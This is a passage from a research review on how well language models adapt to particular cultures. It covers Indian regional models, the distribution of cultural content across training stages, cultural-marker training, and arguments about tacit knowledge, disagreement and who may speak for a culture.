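| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M 24B | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on India, and it lost more on the United States. The smaller changes mean very little, because the test had just 46 questions about India. Sarvam-M's drop from 0.81 to 0.79, for example, amounts to about one question. Agarwal and colleagues asked each question with the options in all 120 possible orders, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't add questions.

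The table is also not a strict before-and-after comparison. Developers of Indian models often started from a version without instruction training, but Agarwal and colleagues compared against the instruction-tuned version because the tests require a model that follows instructions. A lower score could therefore mean that the Indian developers' instruction training was weaker than Meta's or Google's, rather than that Indian text had displaced existing knowledge.

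The largest loss was on norms. When the prompt named only the country, Mistral classified 61% of NormAd's Indian scenes correctly, compared with 35% for Sarvam-M. In one scene, Emily passes the salt at dinner using only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral classified this as unacceptable, while Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable.

Sarvam-M also scored lower than Mistral when the prompt stated the exact rule, with 64% compared with 78% on Indian scenes. If Sarvam-M had only lost information about Indian customs, stating the rule should have closed the gap. It also scored lower on American scenes with the rule stated, with 77% compared with 88%, so part of the gap probably came from a weaker ability to apply rules of any kind.

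### Values and opinions

No model was close to India on both axes of the cultural map. When the prompt named no country, all six Indian models were further from India on the map than the United States is.

Telling models to answer as an average person in India moved the global ones about 20% closer to India, but the Indian ones only about 6%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training may have made the models more rigid. Another possibility is that some of them follow instructions poorly. When the prompt stated the exact rule, four of the six scored only 39 to 43% on NormAd's Indian scenes, where guessing would have scored 33%. Asking the survey questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States.

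For the opinion questions, the team first measured how similar a model's answers were to each country's. Similarity, S, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The normalised alignment measure is

alignment = [S(model, India) − S(model, US)] / [1 − S(India, US)].

Suppose a model's answers to one question have a similarity of 0.50 to India's and 0.58 to the United States', and the two countries have a similarity of 0.60 to each other. The result is

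(0.50 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.60) = −0.08 / 0.40 = −0.20.

The model leans towards the United States by a fifth of the largest possible amount. The score is the difference between the model's distances from the two countries, divided by the distance between the countries. That difference can't be larger than the distance between the countries, so the score runs from −1 to +1. The division makes questions comparable, since a model has little room to lean either way if Indians and Americans nearly agree.

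Sarvam-M averaged −0.22, a stronger lean towards the United States than Mistral's. In the survey, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern the country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". Many developers would prefer that answer regardless of the survey results, so a low score on this measure isn't always a fault.

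No model had a statistically significant lean towards India, and three of the Indian models scored close to 0. But this measure shows only which country a model is closer to, not how close it is. On similarity to Indian answers alone, all four Indian models in the table scored higher than the global models they were built on, with Aryabhatta at 0.59, for example, and its base model Gemma at 0.23. Four of the six Indian models also had a higher similarity to Indian answers than the American public, which scored 0.48.

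This doesn't necessarily mean that they had learned Indian opinions, because the four in the table had also moved closer to American answers. Their answers may have become more evenly spread over the options. On military rule, Indian answers were scattered across every option, including refusal, so a model that chose at random would match them fairly well.

### Writing with an Indian model

Survey answers may reveal little about how a model affects ordinary work, so Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indian participants to write four short texts each. One was about a favourite food, one about a favourite festival, one about a favourite public figure, and the last was an email asking a boss for time off. Some participants wrote unaided, while others got suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

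For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. Sarvam-M did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

A third group used Sarvam-M with an added instruction that the user was Indian. The model's first suggestions then named Indian things every time, but still described them from an outsider's point of view, in generic or exotic terms such as "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of "lights and laughter". This is one of the clearest examples of shallow adaptation in use.

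Agarwal and colleagues also used an embedding model to compare the texts with those that participants wrote without AI. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the added instruction. The Indian model's advantage was statistically significant but small. An embedding model mostly captures what a text is about, so it may miss differences in tone that an Indian reader would notice.

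### What these models had learned from

The training data described in the developers' technical reports may explain this. According to Agarwal and colleagues, almost every Indian model relied on instruction data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the Western text used in pretraining. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages. They added limited native material, such as 6,000 Hindi articles from the how-to site WikiHow. A model can learn Hindi from such data without learning much about India.

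The study therefore can't show whether data written by Indian communities would work, because none of these models were trained mainly on such data. The Indian material also came late in training and much of it was translated, and the study can't separate these two possible explanations for the results. A better test would use the same native text to pretrain one model and fine-tune another.

Krutrim-2 is the closest to a test of starting cultural adaptation earlier in training. Agarwal and colleagues say it seems to have been trained from scratch by an Indian company, yet it leaned strongly towards the United States. They don't say how much of its training text came from India. They also note that they had no Indian model on the scale of the leading commercial systems to test.

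### Native text from the start

Regional models in other countries give a better idea of what early training on native text can do, at least for knowledge. Chae and colleagues tested ten models in six languages on questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. Some of the regional models were Llama 3 with additional training, but the Korean company Naver trained HyperClovaX mainly on large amounts of Korean text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the national tests and the average over all six.

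| Model | Chinese | Korean | Norwegian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 81.7 | 87.6 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2 72B (China) | 85.3 | 55.9 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 123B (France) | 67.9 | 57.2 | 81.2 | 76.3 |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | 54.1 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 68.4 |

Qwen2 had the best score of any model on the Chinese questions. HyperClovaX was well behind GPT-4o on the Korean ones, and Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against the popular claim that a country's own model understands it best. But HyperClovaX beat both Qwen2 and Mistral by more than 14 points on the Korean questions, despite having a lower average than either. Korean text therefore probably added Korean knowledge, although some of the questions tested language skills. The gain wasn't enough to make up for GPT-4o's greater general ability.

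Regional models built on Llama 3 did worse. Typhoon, a Thai model with 8 billion parameters, scored about 27 points below GPT-4o on the Thai questions. GPT-4o, Mistral and Qwen2 all did far better on questions about Norwegian society than a Swedish research centre's model for the Nordic languages. Size probably explains much of this, since the regional models were much smaller. Chae and colleagues also warn that developers of regional models often neglect basic safety, which is another drawback of replacing a large company's model with a local one.

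However, native-language text doesn't guarantee local values. Chae and colleagues cite work by Naous and others that found Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic. People also write about Western products, films and politics in Arabic, so filtering text by language is a weak way to select for culture.

### Whether Chinese models have Chinese values

China is the best place to look for a regional model with local values because its companies train large models from scratch, but the evidence on whether those models hold Chinese values conflicts. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models' responses to statements from debates, using synthetic labels for Hofstede's cultural dimensions. It concludes that models reflect the values of the country that developed them, and that changing the prompt language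 generally makes no significant difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) argues that American values persist in Chinese models.

Both could be right, because a Chinese model might be more collectivist than an American one and still be closer to the American public than to the Chinese public. A difference between the models would therefore not show that the Chinese model is aligned with Chinese people.

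Differences between models also seem to be more stable than the models' absolute scores. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found that models kept the same rank order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, even though their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. It is therefore easier to establish which of two models is more collectivist than to say how close either is to a country's values. Khan and colleagues' unstable results, by contrast, came from scores on individual questions and choices.

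It is also unclear which stage of training produces these differences. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek filtered US-specific views out of the training data for DeepSeek-V2. The model then did worse on US-focused alignment tests. Filtering training data can evidently weaken one country's influence on a model, but this result doesn't show that the model moved closer to Chinese values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that post-training plays a decisive role in the worldview a model expresses. If so, a country could change a model's values without paying for pretraining, if it had the right post-training data.

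A new dataset from East and South-East Asia could test regional models better than the usual surveys. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose realistic questions they considered important and distinctive for their culture. They ranked the values that should guide the answer and then wrote an answer, both for their culture and for themselves.

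Yao and colleagues found that a person's answers to a general values questionnaire poorly predicted their priorities in these situations. A regional model could therefore match a country on the WVS map and still give advice that people there would find odd, or the reverse. Participants kept only questions on which they thought their culture differed from others, so the dataset would exaggerate the differences between countries if researchers treated it as a sample of everyday requests.

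### How much culture each stage contains

Pretraining costs far more than post-training, so most universities, start-ups and communities can influence only the later stages. To find out how much cultural content those stages contain, Sahu and colleagues had a language model label samples from public datasets. The table shows one of these datasets for each stage. Its last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of each sample that is mathematics.

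| Stage | Dataset | Items labelled | Cultural | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65% | under 0.1% |
| Instruction training | Dolci Instruct | 1.5 million | 12% | 42% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 62,000 | 18% | 4% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% | 89% |

Sahu and colleagues call this narrowing the "culture funnel". They describe a consistent decline, but the cultural share rises between instruction and preference data. Much of this rise comes from the mix of subjects, because so little of the preference data is mathematics. Within the humanities, the cultural share fell from 49% of instruction prompts to 36% of preference prompts, and the social sciences showed a similar drop.

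The fall in cultural content after pretraining is partly due to the method. The model labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the user's prompts in the post-training data, and a long web page is more likely to mention a holiday or a city than a one-line request. The CulturaX sample also included up to 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, which gives small languages much more weight than they have in ordinary training. On the other hand, the instruction sample left out categories of programming data with little cultural content, so the share in the full dataset is probably below 12%.

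The labels are uncertain. People often disagreed about which prompts were cultural, and the model's agreement with their majority judgment (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.11 for prompts in traditional Chinese to 0.61 for those in Hindi. These checks used prompts from the Aya dataset, not from the four datasets in the table. Labeling errors could easily account for the difference between 12% and 18%, but hardly for the one between 65% and under 1%.

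Most of the cultural content at every stage was facts about a culture or passing references to foods, holidays, places and people. Much less of it covered how people treat one another or what they believe is right. More pretraining text of the same kind might therefore improve a model's knowledge but have little effect on its norms and values.

Cultural content is also uneven within languages. Of the cultural items in Arabic pretraining text that the model could link to a place, 19% concerned Egypt and 5% Iraq. This may help explain why leading models seemed to know more about Egypt in Abdoli and colleagues' comparison, though that result is uncertain. Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but after a certain point it didn't raise the share of cultural content.

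India was the most common place in the cultural content of both the pretraining and the instruction data. This seems inconsistent with the poor results of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. The sampling probably explains part of this, since India has many languages and the CulturaX sample gave each of them similar weight. In the English text, 18% of located cultural items concerned the United States and 8% concerned India. The number of references to India also does not show who wrote them.

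A low share of cultural content in post-training doesn't prove that a model has forgotten what it learned earlier. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training erases. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, post-trained models gave the local answer once the prompt mentioned the country, so at least some of that knowledge survives.

### Adding cultural data and labelling it

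Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of making post-training more cultural. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the instruction dataset into 66 other languages, so the results concern translated material, not text that members of a culture wrote.

One experiment fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a finished model with 3.35 billion weights, on cultural items alone, using 15% of this data. The model gained only 0.2 points on NormAd, and it lost 0.8 points on BLEnD and 5.0 points in mathematics. Such losses are not surprising, because training only on cultural items leaves out most of the material that maintains a model's other skills.

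The other experiment kept all the data and added cultural markers, which are labels that describe each training example. For the request "Write a formal email to my boss in Korea", the labels identify the task as writing, the place as Korea and the relevant aspect of culture as "dynamics", meaning the way people interact. During training, these labels appear after the user's request and again at the beginning of the model's answer.

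Users won't normally type such labels, so the model has to learn to do without them. Sahu and colleagues removed all the labels from the request in half of the examples, and also removed about half of the labels from each example at random. The model therefore had to infer from the request alone which labels to put first in its answer. The rest of the answer then followed from those labels, much as it might if the user had named the country. This could help the model connect scattered examples of the same kind and use them when they are relevant, although it adds no information about Korea.

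They trained two copies of Tiny Aya's base model, one with markers and one without. The table gives their accuracy.

| Test | Without markers | With markers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 65.4 | 73.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | 30.0 | 29.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 41.3 | 47.3 | +6.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 47.2 | +2.3 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 0.0 |

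The markers helped most on norms and not at all on everyday cultural knowledge, as one would expect from a method that organises existing data without adding facts. Sahu and colleagues list the three gains in their blog post but leave out the loss on BLEnD.

The markers helped most on NormAd and BBQ, possibly because the instructions for the labelling model included examples from both benchmarks. NormAd's scenes illustrated culture as "dynamics", and BBQ's questions illustrated culture as "bias". The answers didn't leak into the training data, but the labels may have taught the model to recognise these types of question. The experiment used markers for subject, task and place as well as culture, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

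The gain on NormAd also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. When Sahu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the markers lowered the score from 68.6 to 64.7. With English questions, the markers also raised the score by 2.8 points without reasoning but lowered it by 3.7 points with reasoning. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

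Neither experiment tests whether cultural content has to be added during pretraining. The markers did better and were added earlier, in the first round of fine-tuning after pretraining, while the filtered data was added after a model had finished instruction training. But the two experiments also used different amounts of data and started from different models.

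## Arguments that deeper adaptation has a limit in principle

Shallow adaptation may have practical causes. Researchers may have too little data from members of the culture, prompts may fail to bring out what a model has already learned, or cultural training may come too late. If so, more work and money could close the gap. Alternatively, deep adaptation may require something that no dataset, constitution or archive can supply, and some of the gap would then remain however well researchers did their work.

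Both explanations could be right about different things. The Iraqi names for banknotes are a clear case of missing data, while the manners at an Iraqi dinner table might be harder to supply. The second explanation also combines two claims, one about what a model can learn and one about what people can agree it should do. Even if a model could imitate the manners of any family in Egypt, people might not agree which family it should imitate.

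### Culture as practice

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 tests of language models and found that most treat culture as a set of facts or average attitudes. The paper contrasts this with the work of anthropologists such as Clifford Geertz, who described culture as "webs of significance" that people weave. Geertz thought understanding a culture required "thick description", a detailed account of what an action means to the people involved. The paper also draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people perform roles for one another in everyday encounters.

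*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) gives an example from a study of Latina students at an American high school. Lupe, speaking Spanish, asks Patricia, a member of a rival gang, what she is looking at. Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that". Patricia has taken Lupe's use of Spanish as a claim to be authentically Mexican, and she rejects it. A dataset could record that Spanish is a sign of Mexican identity at this school, but it would be harder to record how the students decide, in exchanges like this one, who can use that sign.

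Both papers mainly criticize existing tests and datasets, and neither argues that models can never learn such things. A model that has only been evaluated with poor tests might still do well on a better one. AlKhamissi and colleagues want tests in which a model has to deal with competing norms in a realistic situation, and Zhou and colleagues suggest studying conversations in which people enforce or dispute a norm.

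### Knowledge that nobody writes down

People rarely explain the customs they take for granted, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem for collections of statements about cultures, such as CultureBank. For example, many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop". A Midwesterner's use of the word is a sign of where they come from, but the statement "Midwesterners say pop" records what people believe about Midwesterners. They conclude that a system trained on such statements can learn only stereotypes, some of which may be out of date. For instance, people still describe "authentic" residents of Pittsburgh in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or universities.

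This argument applies to text about a culture, but much less to text that its members write in everyday life. Ordinary messages from the Midwest would include the word "pop" even if nobody commented on it. Some unwritten rules show up this way in what people write, and a model could learn them from enough examples.

A stronger version of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes two kinds that the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from having and using a body, while collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a society. The collective kind matters more for a system that gives advice in writing.

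*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) offers some experimental evidence of a limit by testing how well written rules can convey a concept to a language model. Performance levelled off for 65 concepts, most of which concerned the identities and social groups of a text's writer and intended readers. The results suggested that the models lacked this knowledge, rather than having it but being unable to state it as rules. The paper connects the finding to Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Constitutions would be especially vulnerable to such a limit. But the experiment tested particular models, so it can't rule out that better training would supply the missing knowledge.

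There are also good reasons to think that models can learn some tacit knowledge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* points out that understanding ordinary language already requires it. Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which means following a rule that is represented only implicitly and that affects behaviour. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can learn from experts' decisions and describe the knowledge behind them in a way that helps novices. Those decisions had been recorded, but decisions in family life often are not.

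*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a reply in which Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that develops in conversation within small, closed groups. They say language models can't currently access this knowledge. Many families and religious communities also pass on much of what they know in conversation. Recordings could give models some of this knowledge, so the remaining obstacle might be whether people would agree to be recorded. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a model could have an implicit rule in Davies's sense without having the social understanding Collins means.

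### Stated values and conduct

People often act differently from the values they state, so a model that matches a survey perfectly may still misrepresent how people live. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that rating scales leave out the circumstances that shape moral decisions. They also cite work by Li and others that found a similar mismatch in language models. Models that expressed little bias still showed large differences between social groups in simulated decisions.

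One remedy is to train models on records of what people do, such as their choices, conversations or disputes, although these records are harder to collect than survey answers and more likely to invade people's privacy. More data would describe people's principles and conduct more accurately, but it wouldn't settle which of the two a model should follow. Suppose that most people in a country say bribery is never justified, but many of them pay small bribes to get a permit. A model adapted to that country could condemn the practice or explain how much people usually pay.

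### Norms that change after the data are collected

A dataset records a culture at one point in time, so it goes out of date as norms change. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 12% of the papers mentioned this problem. The natural solution is to update the data, and Bagheri Nezhad recommends treating cultural datasets as resources that need ongoing maintenance. This work never ends, but people face the same problem when they move abroad and their knowledge of home gradually goes out of date. Changing norms are therefore weak evidence for a limit in principle, unless they change faster than anyone can record them.

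Two methods from 2026 treat culture as something that changes, although both deal with a much shorter timescale. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, designed a system called DyCAC that adjusts to a speaker during a conversation without any training. It starts with Hofstede's six scores for many countries. At each turn, a language model selects several country profiles that seem to fit what the speaker has said. It gives each profile a prior, based on the conversation so far, and a fit score for the latest remark. The weight of country i is

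weight(i) = prior(i) × fit(i) / Σⱼ prior(j) × fit(j).

The system averages the profiles using these weights and blends the result with a direct estimate of the speaker's style:

new profile = (1 − λ) × weighted average + λ × style estimate.

Suppose two countries have individualism scores of 90 and 30, equal priors, and fit scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the weighted average is 75. If the speaker's own style suggests a score of 55 and λ is 0.5, the new profile has an individualism score of 65. The model uses the profile to plan its reply, then repeats the process after the next remark.

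On SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, DyCAC raised Qwen 2.5 7B's overall score from 3.56 to 3.80. Without the cultural profile, the score was 3.61, so the profile seems to matter. The case for blending several countries, rather than using only the best-matching one, is weaker. On a test about emotions in different cultures, blending raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 41.15 to 41.90 on the written part and from 34.99 to 37.55 on the part that combined text with other media.

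DyCAC updates its estimate of the speaker but keeps the national profiles fixed, so it would not reflect a shift in a country's attitudes to authority over ten years. It also treats a remark about personal freedom as evidence that someone resembles an American, so it could classify a passing mood as a national trait. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Hofstede's scores describe whole countries and miss smaller cultures within them.

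*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead represents culture as part of a model's internal state. The system separates the task from two kinds of cultural information: explicit signs, such as idioms and forms of address, and less obvious signals, such as tone and indirectness. It combines the two kinds into a list of numbers that guides its answer, then estimates which culture the answer reflects. If the estimate differs too much from the original list, the system revises the list and answers again.

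On CultureAtlas, a collection of true and false statements about customs around the world, CALM had an F1 score of 89.1, compared with 93.1 for GPT-4. Removing the reflection step reduced CALM's score to 85.3. Shen and colleagues attribute the results to CALM's design rather than the size of the underlying model, but size clearly mattered too, since the same design scored 76.8 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 89.1 with the 32-billion-parameter version.

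CALM's reflection step checks the answer against the model's own representation of the culture. If that representation is wrong, the system could reject a good answer that doesn't match it. The step can make answers more consistent, but it can't replace a member of the culture who notices the mistake. The tests also used fixed datasets, and Shen and colleagues leave changes over time to future work. Neither study compared a culture's norms before and after a change, so neither shows that a model can keep up with such changes.

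### Disagreement and groups smaller than nations

A model can't match everyone's values when members of a culture disagree. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement within each of five countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues object to tests that count every answer but the majority's as an error, because arguments about norms are part of a culture. They recommend recording these disputes, including who holds which view and why.

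Another possible solution is to adapt models to smaller groups, whose members may agree more. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this idea with 6,919 Reddit communities. The model gets a profile of a community, a post and about four replies. In the first task, it has to choose the reply the community preferred, as measured by votes. In the second, it estimates how support was divided among the replies. In the third, it gets the votes and has to identify the community they came from. In the fourth, it writes a reply in the community's style.

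The table gives results for three of the 17 models. The last column shows each model's accuracy at naming the community without seeing the votes, as a share of its accuracy when it saw them.

| Model | Chose the preferred reply | Named the community | Accuracy kept without votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 84% | 92% |
| GLM-4 32B | 36% | 67% | 70% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of any model at choosing the preferred reply, where guessing would score about 25%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were far better at naming the community, and they could do this almost as well without the votes. This is similar to shallow adaptation, because the models could often recognise a community from its topics and vocabulary while failing to predict what its members would approve of.

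The low scores may not mean that the models misunderstood the communities' values, because a reply can also get votes for being funny or posted early. Reddit shows only the difference between votes for and against, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the actual numbers. Without scores from community members, it is unclear how much better than 40% anyone could do. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, named the right community only 29% of the time, perhaps because a 1,024-token limit cut off its answers.

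Some of the results favour the practical explanation. Models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers, which probably supply less training data. They also did better when given a community's actual conversations than when given a summary of its values, which suggests that examples can convey some of what a written rule leaves out.

People within smaller groups still disagreed, however. On average, support was spread about as widely as an even split among three replies, although Lin and Wei's method of estimating votes may exaggerate the spread. Estimating how support was divided was also harder than choosing a favourite. The best model's ranking of the replies correlated at only 0.17 with the community's.

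Better predictions would help a developer see where people disagree, but they wouldn't determine which answer a model should give. The community may also disagree about whether the model should follow the majority or present both sides.

### Who may share and who may speak

A community may reserve knowledge of a ceremony or story for certain members, or allow people to share it only in a particular place. A model could probably learn the words if someone supplied them, so the obstacle is permission. The community could still share the rule that a subject is restricted without sharing the knowledge. A model that declined to describe the ceremony and explained why would then follow the community's norms more closely than one that knew every detail. Permission can also cover how a model uses what it has learned. Zhou and colleagues note that some people may want technology to understand their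 dialect but not to speak it.

Even when members of a community are willing to share their knowledge, it may be unclear who can speak for the others. AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on *Writing Culture*, a 1986 collection edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, for the idea that a description of a culture is partly the work of the person who writes it. An annotator's answers reflect their class, age, religion and own relationship with a tradition. A larger sample would show more accurately what members think, but it would not give the people sampled a right to decide for everyone else. The scholars or elders whom a community does recognise may also hold minority views.

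Textbooks, museums and translators also face this objection, because they represent cultures without unanimous permission. People deal with this by criticising and correcting their work. Developers could make models easier to criticise and correct by naming who contributed and letting others challenge the result. But a widely used model may have more influence than any one textbook, which makes the question of who has the authority to represent a culture more pressing.

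Many applications also don't need to represent a culture. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers aim for localisation, adapting a particular product for a particular group of users. A shopping assistant should avoid food that breaks a customer's religious rules, and a recipe app can suggest ingredients sold nearby. In a health chatbot, differences in medical knowledge may matter more than nationality, and asking patients about their needs may work better than guessing from their background. Localisation makes political choices smaller and easier to see, but it doesn't remove them all. A website that offers "Spanish", for example, still has to favour one variety of the language.

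Some ways of speaking depend on the speaker having had a certain kind of life. Zhou and colleagues describe a podcast generated by Google's NotebookLM in which one artificial host mentions old Hollywood films "your grandma might watch" and the other responds as if remembering them. Between people, such an exchange would draw on shared experience and build rapport. More training could make it sound more natural, but couldn't give either host the family experience it implies. This limit holds in principle, but it is narrow, because a model can explain what the films meant to an older generation without pretending to belong to a family.

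### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about future experiments.

| What researchers could test | If the causes are practical | If there is a limit in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Larger amounts of native-written data | Gains continue until models do about as well as members of the culture | Gains level off while models are still clearly worse than members |
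| Tasks that were not part of training | Models apply what they learned to new situations | Gains stay close to the questions and formats used in training |
| Judgments by members of the culture | Members increasingly agree that the answers are good | Members keep finding the answers foreign, or keep disagreeing about them |

Studies of native-written data have mostly used a fixed amount, so there is little direct evidence on the first test. In Bagheri Nezhad's review of more than 50 papers, the amount of training data was one of the strongest predictors of how well models work in a language, but it did not guarantee good reasoning about local culture. The review also mentions DaKultur, a Danish project in which people found the results more acceptable with data from native speakers than with translated data. If improvement levelled off as data was added, it could mean that the remaining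 knowledge can't be taught, or that contributors kept writing about festivals and food. To tell which, researchers would need to vary the subjects and the training method as well as the amount of data.

Lin and Wei found encouraging evidence of transfer. After they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the preferences of Reddit communities, it predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than the original model did when prompted with each person's demographic details. This comparison with prompting doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about communities and how much from practice at choosing between options. Bagheri Nezhad cites less encouraging work by Qiu and others, who found that models acting as web agents showed much weaker cultural awareness while browsing real sites than in simpler tests.

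The third test can distinguish a limit on learning from a lack of agreement. If members of a culture consistently say that a model's answers sound foreign, even after better data and training, the model is probably failing to learn something they share. If half of them approve of an answer and half reject it, a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem. A fair test would include the divisive subjects that Guo and colleagues left out and report results separately for groups within the culture.
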